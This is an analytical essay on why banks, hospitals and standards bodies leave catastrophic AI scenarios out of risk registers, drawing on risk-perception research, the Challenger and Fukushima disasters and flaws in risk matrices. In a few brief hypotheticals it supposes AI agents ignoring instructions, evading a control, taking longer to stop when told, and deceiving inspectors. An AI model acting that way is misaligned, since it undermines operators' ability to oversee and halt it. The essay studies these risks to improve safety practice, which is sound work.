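Generative AI was easily the most unknown of the seven hazards, and the workers dreaded it slightly more than phishing. Yet they did not rate it as very risky, scoring it more than two points below phishing. At first sight, this supports the misjudgement explanation.

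However, the researchers defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples. The workers were rating a tool that many of them probably used, not agents that ignore instructions or the end of humanity, and 3.9 is a reasonable answer to the question they got. The comparison is also uneven, because phishing and identity theft are crimes, harmful by definition, whereas generative AI is a product that might or might not do harm.

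### Useful technologies seem safer

The Italian workers gave their lowest risk ratings to browsing the internet and generative AI, two of the most useful things on the list. This fits psychologists' finding that, for many technologies, the more useful people think something is, the safer they tend to think it is. Actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because people have little reason to put up with a dangerous technology that doesn't benefit them.

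Several studies have found this inverse relation for AI. Gabbiadini and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw AI as riskier to society tended to see it as less valuable to society. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, people who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the German public and −0.30 among the academic experts. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may adjust the two judgements to fit each other because it is uncomfortable to see something as both very useful and very dangerous.

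Another explanation is that people answer a question about risk by reporting their overall opinion. After controlling for the number of deaths people expected and several other features, Gregory and Mendelsohn found that lay people gave lower dread and risk ratings to products and technologies they enjoyed. Economic benefits had a similar but weaker effect. They concluded that a risk rating is a net rating, with some of the benefit already subtracted.

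The strength of the effect depends on how researchers ask. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between perceived risk and benefit across their 30 hazards, and the original study hadn't either. But they had one group rate the risks and another the benefits, and told each to ignore the other side. Brauner and colleagues asked the same people about both, one after the other, which gave them more opportunity to make their answers agree. Risk assessment at a bank is more like the second case, since the people who assess an AI agent's risks usually know why the bank wants it.

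This could distort a risk register even if everyone is honest. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bank's payments agent has an expected loss of $3 million a year and saves $10 million. The risk manager likes the agent and unconsciously underestimates the loss at $1 million. An unpopular old system has an expected loss of $2 million, which the manager estimates correctly. The bank then fixes the old system first, although the agent is the larger risk. The board also counts the savings twice, once in the lowered estimate of the loss and again when it weighs that estimate against the savings.

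The mechanism is less convincing for catastrophic scenarios such as losing control of AI, which nobody finds useful. For the payments agent's usefulness to reduce concern about catastrophe, the manager's good opinion of the agent would have to spread to AI in general, and then to a scenario that involves other companies' systems. That may well happen, especially at a bank that has staked its strategy on AI, but these surveys don't show it. The weaker correlation among the academics is another reason for caution, because it suggests that people who know more about AI may find it easier to see it as both useful and dangerous.

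### Psychological distance

Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how remote an event feels, whether because it is far off in time or place, affects other people or seems unlikely. According to construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think about distant events in abstract terms and about close ones in concrete detail. For example, someone might think of next year's holiday as a rest, but the day before leaving, think about whether the passports are packed.

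A catastrophic AI scenario seems distant in all of these ways. It lies in the future, it would probably start at a frontier developer or in another company's systems, and many people doubt that it will ever happen. A hospital risk committee might therefore discuss "loss of control over AI" in the abstract, agree that it sounds serious and move on. It would probably spend much longer on an agent that keeps cancelling operations on a Saturday night when the only person with the password is away.

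There seems to be little evidence that distance affects how practitioners judge AI catastrophe in particular. The closest result in the surveys concerns optimism bias, a related tendency to think bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than to others. Carbone and colleagues asked the Italian workers how much at risk they were from cyber threats, compared with people of the same age and IT expertise. On a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to +2 (much more), workers outside IT averaged −0.56 and IT workers −1.12. Most people can't be safer than people just like them, so many of these workers must have been wrong. The stronger bias among IT workers suggests that technical staff aren't immune and may even be more prone to it.

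Optimism bias doesn't apply well to national or global disasters. A bank can believe that its staff are better than other banks' at spotting phishing emails, but it can't believe that it would keep making payments if the national payment system collapsed. It could still believe that its own agents would never contribute to such a collapse. If every bank believed this, each would leave prevention to the others.

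Giving distant events less weight can be reasonable. An unlikely disaster 20 years away deserves less of a hospital's attention than a likely one this winter. Discounting an event is a mistake when it gets less weight than its probability and timing justify. Researchers could test for this by giving two similar groups of risk managers the same scenario with the same stated probability, set in their own organisation for one group and in an unnamed country for the other. If the first group rated it much higher, distance would be lowering the second group's rating.

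### From group averages to a single risk manager

Sjöberg raises a more basic objection to the psychometric studies in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*. He argues that the psychometric approach explains only about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, and that it seems successful only because the studies analyse averages.

An example shows how large this illusion can be. Suppose that dread explains 20% of the variation in individual ratings of risk, and that the other 80% comes from the peculiarities of individual people, which are unrelated to one another. If researchers average the ratings of 100 people, most of those peculiarities cancel out, and their share shrinks from 80 to 80/100 = 0.8. The share that dread explains in the averages is then

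20 / (20 + 0.8) ≈ 96%

Nothing about the people has changed. Dread still explains only a fifth of what any one of them thinks.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey of the German public, gives an example of such a high figure. It averaged everyone's answers for each of the 71 statements. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the differences between statements in how positively people saw them. In the 2025 paper, which compared people rather than statements, the figure for the public was 82%. Even that is probably too high for a single judgement, because each person's score was an average over 15 statements.

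Slovic and colleagues had noticed the problem and checked their own data on 95 lay people. The first column of figures below shows whether hazards with higher average ratings on a characteristic also seemed riskier. The other columns show, for particular hazards, whether people who rated the hazard higher on that characteristic also thought it was riskier.

| Correlation with perceived risk | Across 30 hazards | Across people, average hazard | Across people, nuclear power |
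|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Desire to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The correlations fall sharply when studies stop averaging, but not all of the fall comes from averaging. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) points out that most studies that stopped averaging also changed the question, from why some hazards seem riskier than others to why some people see more risk than others. The two-dimensional model was built to answer the first question and might do worse on the second for reasons unrelated to averaging. For example, if everybody dreads nuclear power about equally, dread can't explain why people disagree about its risk, even if it is the reason they all think it is risky. *Participant-focused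 analysis* (2008) reports that the usual dimensions explain individuals' judgements better than researchers had thought.

Sjöberg's criticism therefore leaves intact the finding that people tend to see dreaded hazards as risky, but it limits what the finding can predict. Group averages are a reasonable guide to which technologies the public will want the government to regulate. But a bank's risk register often depends on one manager and a small committee, so the individual figures are more relevant there. Among the Italian workers, the correlation between dread of generative AI and its perceived risk was 0.47, so differences in dread accounted for about 22% of the differences in perceived risk. Other things accounted for the rest. For a risk manager, these might include what the bank's rules require, who sits on the committee and how much time there is.

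## The view that organisations screen out rare disasters

A bank's risk register can omit a catastrophic AI scenario even if most of the people who work on the register take the scenario seriously. An engineer who sees an agent ignore an instruction may not know that the same thing happened at another bank. The risk manager may raise the matter and get no answer. The risk committee may agree that it sounds worrying but put it off until the next meeting because the agenda is full.

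Sociologists developed this kind of explanation by studying disasters and the plans organisations make for them.

### How organisations lose sight of a hazard

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, thought that large disasters usually have a long history of missed information. His paper *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976) compared the public inquiries into three British disasters. In one of them, at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, a train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing, and 11 people died. The railway knew that a train could arrive about 24 seconds after the warning lights came on, and the haulage company knew that its lorry needed about a minute to cross. The company had written to the railway after an earlier near miss at a similar crossing, but the railway dismissed its concerns.

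Turner found that the disasters shared several features. The institutions held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous, ignored complaints from outsiders, and worried about "decoy" problems that distracted them from a greater danger. At Aberfan in Wales, a heap of coal waste slid onto the village in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Earlier worries had centred on the fine, wet waste on the heap rather than on the danger that the heap itself would slide.

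Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied what happens when people do notice a fault, and called the process the "normalization of deviance". Engineers see something that breaks their own standard, investigate it, and find a reason to think it tolerable. If nothing bad happens, the exception becomes the new standard, and they judge the next, larger exception against it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that the loss of the space shuttle Challenger resulted from a terrible mistake rather than misconduct. Her evidence came from NASA's original documents, the official investigators' interviews and her own.

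Lee Clarke, another American sociologist, used the term "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999) for disaster plans that have no real chance of working but reassure the public and the organisation itself. His examples include plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war and for cleaning up enormous oil spills. Planners with no experience of such a disaster tend to treat it as a bigger version of something they can already handle. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the oil companies' plan called for equipment to arrive within about five hours. It took about 14, partly because the barge that should have carried it was under repair.

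### Challenger's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each booster consisted of steel segments, and two thin rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. The second ring was a backup.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the fault back to 1977. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, filled a casing with water at high pressure, and the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. This would loosen the grip on the rings just after ignition. Thiokol's engineers didn't expect it to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable".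 He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed. The first warned of leaks and "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never got copies.

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. A year later, Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the pressure had risen. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, a senior official waived that requirement. Many managers still believed that the second ring would nearly always work.

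According to the commission's records, gas eroded, heated or blew past seals in the booster joints or nozzles on two of the first nine flights and on 12 of the next 15. One likely cause of the increase was that NASA had raised the air pressure it used to test the seals for leaks, and the air blew holes in the putty that protected the seals.

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas erodes a ring by 0.053 inches | The review before the next flight doesn't consider it |
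| Early 1984 | More erosion; engineers calculate a maximum of 0.090 inches | NASA accepts it, because a test ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Soot passes the first ring on the coldest launch so far | Reviewers call the condition "acceptable" |
| April 1985 | Erosion of 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint, when the latest predicted maximum was 0.070 | Marshall restricts launches, then waives the restriction for six flights in a row |
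| December 1985 | A Thiokol task force is still looking for a fix | Thiokol asks NASA to close the problem |

This closely matches the process Vaughan describes. Each time, engineers investigated the damage and gave a reason to keep flying, and the limit on acceptable damage moved. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how repeated fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

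Turner's explanation fits too. After the January 1985 flight, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis that mentioned low temperature as a concern. By the time it reached the top level of review, it was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. When the commission asked a Thiokol engineer why he had requested closure of a problem his colleagues were still trying to solve, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch, which the booster manager later called an error. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, also says she blamed knowledge trapped in separate parts of the organisation.

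### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was 26°F (−3°C). On a conference call the evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the rest of the call from testimony. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said the recommendation appalled him but that he wouldn't launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour, while two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior manager then told the vice president for engineering, Bob Lund, to take off his engineering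 hat and put on his management hat. The managers rejoined the call and recommended launching.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening he felt it had to prove that it wasn't ready, and it couldn't. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' objections or the six waivers.

People on the call had asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he said he had no data to do so. But useful data did exist. The managers looked only at the seven flights with damaged rings in the joints between segments, and those had launched in both warm and cool weather. The undamaged flights made the pattern much clearer. There was damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among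 the seven damaged ones is the number of ways to choose four flights from seven, divided by the number of ways to choose four from 24:

35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.3%

This exaggerates the evidence a little, because all four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test, and the higher pressure also caused damage. Of the 15 flights after that change, six had damage in these joints. If temperature had no effect, the chance that all four cold flights would be among those six is 15/1,365, or about 1.1%. That is still strong evidence that temperature had an effect. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had carefully analysed the flight history.

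### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

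The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger did little to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 successes in a row is

- engineers' estimate: 0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%
- managers' estimate: 0.99999²⁴ ≈ 99.98%

Both the officials and the engineers would have expected the shuttle record they saw, so the record of other rockets was more informative. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might reduce the failure rate to a little below 1 in 100. NASA's officials replied that those rockets carried no crew. NASA eventually lost two of its 135 shuttle flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

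Officials also misread the evidence from the damaged rings. On one flight gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers never meant the beam to crack, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

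Feynman suggested two possible reasons for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or they may have believed the figure because they and their engineers hardly communicated.

### Fukushima's sea defences

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had a much clearer warning than NASA. The table gives heights above the plant's reference sea level. The four reactors that the flood crippled stood on ground at 10 metres.

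| Date | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The highest local record, from the Chilean earthquake of 1960 |
| From 2002 | 5.4 to 6.1 m | A new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | TEPCO's internal calculation |
| March 2011 | About 13 m at the tide gauge; flooding to 14 or 15 m around the main buildings | Reconstruction and marks on the buildings |

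The design heights come from TEPCO's account, and the last row comes from TEPCO (2011) and TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*.

The 2008 figure was based on a 2002 forecast by a government earthquake research body, which gave a 20% chance that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima, within 30 years. According to the Association for the Study of Failure, a Japanese group that studies accidents, TEPCO used this forecast in March 2008 and calculated a wave height of 15.7 metres.

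Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, learned of the estimate in June 2008 and approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the company's method, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). The board never discussed the estimate, and TEPCO later described the calculation as hypothetical. The company gave the estimate to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. It took no protective measures based on the estimate in the 33 months after Muto learned of it.

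The tsunami at Fukushima knocked out the cooling pumps, most of the emergency generators and the wiring, and three reactors melted down. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the disaster "manmade" and all its direct causes foreseeable. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission also found "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four inquiries, found that they mostly agreed about the poor preparation and weak oversight, though TEPCO's own inquiry differed on some points.

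Neither Turner nor Vaughan fully explains this. The warning reached a senior executive within months, so it was not lost, and TEPCO had no series of smaller floods to get used to. The managers had an official method that gave a lower estimate, and a committee to which they could send the higher one. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2016) acknowledges that the plant's tsunami assumption was based on its 2002 guidance, and that its members faced criticism for this after the accident. Power company staff had sat on the committee that wrote the guidance.

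It was reasonable to ask the society to check a surprising result, but much less reasonable to do nothing in the meantime, because some protective measures were fairly cheap. One air-cooled generator survived the flood and kept the power on at reactor 6. A few more generators on high ground, with waterproof rooms for the switchgear and batteries, might have prevented the worst of the accident without a new sea wall.

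Clarke's idea fits the emergency plans better than the sea defences. The government's Investigation Committee, in *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (2011), described an emergency centre about 5 kilometres from the plant, which officials were supposed to use during a nuclear accident. The planners had not considered that an earthquake and a nuclear accident might happen together. Damaged roads and heavy traffic kept staff away, and the phones and power failed. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive material, although a ministry had called in 2009 for protection against radiation. The staff had to leave after an explosion on March 14. At the plant, workers thought the emergency cooling system on reactor 1 was running when it wasn't, and nobody there had years of experience operating it.

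The Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed the disaster on Japanese culture, including obedience and a reluctance to question authority. But Americans had launched Challenger despite their own engineers' objections, and other Japanese operators had prepared better for tsunamis. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a wave of about 13 metres, but it survived because its operator had built it 14.8 metres above sea level, far higher than the tsunami estimates of the time required. At the Tokai plant, the operator began raising the walls around its cooling pumps after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. By March 2011 it had done enough to keep two of the plant's three emergency generators running.

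TEPCO's decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. International House of Japan (2026), in a ten-year review of the accident, says that evidence from the trials showed managers putting off tsunami measures. But Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of Muto and another former executive in 2025, and the criminal courts did not consider the 2002 forecast reliable enough to make such a wave foreseeable. The Diet commission, looking at much the same facts, disagreed with the judges about what TEPCO should have known.

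### Organisations that manage rare hazards well

Not every organisation neglects rare disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant.

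Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits that such organisations share. One is a preoccupation with small failures. In an often-repeated story, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere and had the crew search the deck. The next day the sailor received a commendation. Another habit is deference to expertise, which means that in a crisis whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. At Thiokol, on the night before the launch, managers instead overruled the engineers who knew most about the problem.

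NASA had a group that worked like this, and Feynman praised it: the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate team looked for faults in the programs as a suspicious customer would. It treated any error it found at that stage as very serious, even though no shuttle had been in danger, and it had found only about six. The same agency was responsible for the software and the boosters, which flew on the same shuttle, so an organisation's neglect of a hazard can depend heavily on which part of it handles that hazard.

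Critics of this research point out that its best examples get fast and frequent feedback. A carrier crew lands planes many times a day, and air traffic controllers learn within minutes if two aircraft come too close. Both groups see enough small failures to practise paying attention to them. A good record can also be partly luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a long list of close calls in the American military's control of nuclear weapons, even though it had never had an accidental detonation.

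A bank is in a similar position to the carrier crew for refund errors, but not for a national collapse of payments. The software group suggests a partial solution, since it got most of its feedback from tests and simulators rather than flights. A bank could try to make its agent exceed its limits in a copy of the payment system, and treat any breach as seriously as a real loss. Onagawa is more encouraging in one respect, because its operator prepared for a giant wave without any recent near misses at the site. But the operator had historical evidence of large tsunamis on that coast, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI.

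### Pressures on the people who write AI guidance

Nobody seems to have published a study of how the people who write AI guidance decide which hazards to leave out. Their mandates and finished texts are on record, but any account of how the disaster research applies to them is mostly inference.

The mandates give Turner's explanation some support, because NIST's advisory group had a narrow brief and the Financial Stability Board didn't write its practices for the risks of frontier models. A fault in one model that spread through banks, hospitals and power companies could fall outside every organisation's mandate. NIST also had the Berkeley researchers' proposals on catastrophic risk before it wrote its exclusion clause. The exclusion resembles the neglect of outsiders that Turner described, but NIST may have read the proposals carefully and rejected them. Bias and false answers could act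 as decoys if a committee that has dealt with them thinks it has dealt with AI risk, though no record shows that this has happened.

Consensus is a more straightforward obstacle. ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any important interest group. It doesn't require unanimity, but a few determined objectors can stop a clause. Suppose 20 national delegations discuss a clause on catastrophic misalignment, each has a 10% chance of objecting to the end, independently of the others, and one persistent objection is enough to remove it. The chance that the clause survives is

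0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If each delegation had a 1% chance of objecting to a clause on biased decisions, the clause would survive 82% of the time. These figures are invented, and real committees negotiate and compromise, but the example shows how a standard could omit a hazard that nine out of ten delegations would agree to include. The example applies less to NIST, which asks for comments but decides on the final text itself.

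In the documented case of the Japanese tsunami guidance, a committee's method became the standard that a company used to judge new evidence. AI guidance could work the same way. If hospital staff found that an AI agent had evaded a control, and the guidance had no category for this, they might record it as a software fault and wait for the next edition of the guidance.

Normalised deviance is easier to imagine in the organisations that use AI than among the people who write the guidance. Suppose a bank requires its payments agent to stop within one second of being told to. One day it takes five seconds, and no money is lost. The bank's engineers plausibly blame a slow connection, and a committee raises the limit to ten seconds. A year later the agent takes 12 seconds. If the committee then raises the limit to 15, an author who collects good practice from banks might report that figure as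 normal in the industry. The example is hypothetical, but any guidance that draws on what firms already do has this weakness.

Fear of seeming alarmist may also matter. Boisjoly's colleagues asked him to quantify his concern and went ahead when he couldn't. Someone who proposed a section on loss of control would probably face the same demand, without a record like the 24 earlier shuttle flights to analyse. A committee member who expects to lose the argument might not raise the issue, particularly if doing so would make colleagues take their other suggestions less seriously. This could help explain why people might privately rate the risk as high while their institutions do nothing about it. But a committee also has good reason to ask for evidence, and the finished text doesn't show whether anyone stayed silent.

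Liability could make a company more or less likely to assess rare disasters. TEPCO's 2008 calculation became central evidence in the lawsuits against its executives, so a company lawyer might conclude that it is risky to write down a disaster the company doesn't intend to prevent. But a lawyer could also warn that a court might find the company negligent for never considering the possibility.

A company that wants protection from both dangers may produce something like Clarke's fantasy document. Its policy might require staff to shut down all AI systems promptly in an emergency, although nobody has checked who has the passwords or whether the company can work without those systems. Organisations can also produce such documents after a disaster. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that many "lessons learned" reports exist mainly to prove that somebody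 in authority has done something.

A chapter on catastrophe in a hospital's guidance could easily become another fantasy document. *Worst Cases* (Clarke, 2005) recommends thinking more about a disaster's consequences and less about its probability. A hospital could apply this by running a day-long shutdown drill to see which departments stop working. Even a bad result would show staff which parts of the plan were unrealistic.

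### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Engineers understood how a shuttle booster or a nuclear reactor could fail. Engineers at Thiokol could have explained how hot gas would get past both O-rings in the joint and burst the casing. TEPCO knew that flooding could cut power to the cooling pumps and that a reactor without cooling would melt. Thiokol was unsure how likely the joint was to fail, and TEPCO was unsure how large a tsunami might be, but both had measurements to help estimate these things.

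Researchers can test some possible steps towards catastrophic misalignment, but they have not agreed on a mechanism for the whole process. A bank that leaves the scenario out therefore has no equivalent of TEPCO's 2008 calculation, which showed a tsunami more than twice the height of the company's defences. A deceptive AI system would also be harder to learn from than a damaged O-ring, because anyone who inspected the O-ring after the flight could see the damage.

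The way researchers choose these cases is also a problem. Investigators start with a disaster and look back for warnings, and in any large organisation they will find some. Suppose, with invented figures, that a space agency receives 200 serious warnings in ten years, ignores 100 of them, and suffers one disaster as a result. Investigators would describe in detail the warning that preceded the disaster and have no reason to mention the other 99 ignored warnings. The NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that his colleagues considered the boosters one of the least worrying parts of the shuttle. They had many other concerns, most of which never led to a disaster.

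Challenger and Fukushima therefore show that capable organisations can set aside good warnings, but not how often the warnings they set aside are good. To find that out for AI guidance, researchers would have to collect the hazards proposed to standards bodies during consultations, record which ones the bodies left out and why, and check years later which had caused harm. The consultation responses for several of these documents are already public, so researchers could start collecting the proposed hazards now. Catastrophic scenarios would be the hardest to check, because a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence against them, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

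## The view that scoring methods rank rare catastrophes too low

A bank's risk manager can correctly judge both the probability and the harm of an AI catastrophe and still give it a low score because of the way many organisations combine the two. This can happen even if the manager is unbiased and nobody at the bank has ignored a warning.

Scoring doesn't explain every omission. NIST left speculative risks out of its generative AI profile before anyone had scored them. Scoring becomes a problem later, when a bank or government department lists a catastrophic scenario, rates it, and finds that the rating falls below the threshold for action.

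### A worked example

Each box on a risk matrix has a colour or a score, which sets the priority of the risks in it. Suppose a bank uses this five-by-five grid and multiplies the band numbers:

| Band | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below $10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 5% | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 5% to 20% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 20% to 50% | $10 million to $100 million |
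| 5 | Above 50% | Above $100 million |

The bank counts everyone's losses, not only its own. With invented figures, it compares a run of refund errors with a failure of AI agents across the whole payment system:

| | Chance per year | Loss | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund errors | 30% | $2 million | 4 × 3 = 12 | $600,000 |
| Payment system failure | 0.1% | $10 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $10 million |

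The manager put both risks in the right bands, but the bank would still deal with the refund errors first, even though the expected loss from the payment system failure is almost 17 times as large.

The severity scale is part of the problem because it stops at band 5, so a loss of $10 billion counts the same as a loss of $101 million. If the scale continued in tenfold steps, $10 billion would be in band 7, but the failure would still score only 1 × 7 = 7, which is below 12.

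The larger fault is the multiplication. Each band covers losses or probabilities several times larger than the band below, so the band numbers behave roughly like logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log(probability × loss) = log(probability) + log(loss)

On a grid where every band is ten times the one below, adding the likelihood and severity band numbers would rank risks roughly by expected loss. Risks in bands 3 and 3, 2 and 4, and 1 and 5 would have about the same expected loss, and each pair adds up to 6. Multiplying the numbers instead gives 9, 8 and 5. Multiplication therefore gives a lower score to risks whose two bands are further apart, and the bands of a rare catastrophe are about as far apart as they can be. The steps in the bank's grid are uneven, so adding only roughly corrects this, but with the longer severity scale it ranks the payment system failure (8)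 above the refund errors (7).

The same mistake sometimes appears in official guidance. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, criticises the UK aviation regulator's safety guidance for multiplying band numbers and compares this to thinking that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35.

### What Cox proved

Some faults of risk matrices remain even when users don't multiply scores. Louis Anthony Cox's mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

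One reason is "range compression", in which very different risks get the same score. On the bank's grid, a 0.9% chance of losing $50 billion and a 0.001% chance of losing $150 million both score 5. The expected loss is $450 million for the first and $1,500 for the second.

A matrix can also rank risks in reverse. Cox gives an example with only two bands on each scale. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the bands divide at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above. Suppose that the rarer hazards are also the more severe ones, so that severity = 0.75 − probability:

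| Probability | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

In this example, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated low. Ranking them by coin toss would be right half the time, while using the matrix would always be wrong, which is why Cox calls such matrices "worse than useless". AI risks at a bank probably follow a similar pattern, since refund errors are common and cheap and a national collapse would be rare and ruinous. But the matrix here ranks the rare, severe hazards too high, so the example shows that matrices are unreliable without showing that they always rank catastrophes too low.

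Another of Cox's results does lead to low ratings for rare catastrophes. Suppose a designer wants no risk in a red box to be smaller than any risk in a green one. Every box in the lowest likelihood band includes events with almost no chance of happening, so their expected loss is close to zero however severe they are. Some of those events must be smaller risks than something in a green box, so no box in that band can be red. Cox adds two more conditions: a slight change in a risk should not move it straight from green to red, and boxes with similar risks should have the same colour as far as possible. He proves that the whole band must then be green. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof for project managers.

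A designer who follows these rules must therefore give the lowest priority to everything in the bottom likelihood band, even human extinction. Adding more bands at the bottom would help, because a 0.1% chance would no longer share a band with a one-in-a-billion chance, but the lowest band would still start at zero. Cox's proof also assumes that severity has a maximum. Without a maximum, the box for the rarest and worst events contains risks of every size, and no single colour is right for it.

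### Why organisations keep using matrices

Risk managers have known about these faults for years. JPT, an oil industry magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that recommended risk matrices as best practice. Its list of known problems includes range compression and "centering bias", people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. A manager who avoids band 5 for severity would rank a catastrophe even lower.

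Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges the faults but defends matrices because they keep a workshop on track, produce quick results and get people talking, which can be more useful than the rating itself. This defence is good when a matrix is used to start a discussion, but weak if the bank then works through the list in order of score.

Better labels may help a little. In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* found that matrices did not always communicate risks better than text. People understood matrices better when the labels showed that each step on the scale was a multiple of the one before, as 1, 10 and 100 do. The experiments tested how well people read a matrix, not whether it ranked risks correctly.

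In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, the Australian meteorologists Taggart and Wilke (2025) propose a more thorough fix for hazard warnings: base them on probability forecasts and check them against what happens later. Weather forecasters can do this because they get new results every day. A bank could do it for refund errors, but nobody could check a forecast of AI catastrophe this way.

### Time horizons

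A catastrophe can also score low because the assessment covers too short a period. The UK's national risk assessment is a good example because the government publishes much of the method and a parliamentary inquiry has examined it. For the 2019 assessment, departments scored about 130 risks from 1 to 5 for both likelihood within two years and impact, with each extra point representing a tenfold increase.

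The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the government's risk assessment process had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office team in charge of the process, defended its two-year outlook, arguing that uncertainty grows over longer periods. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

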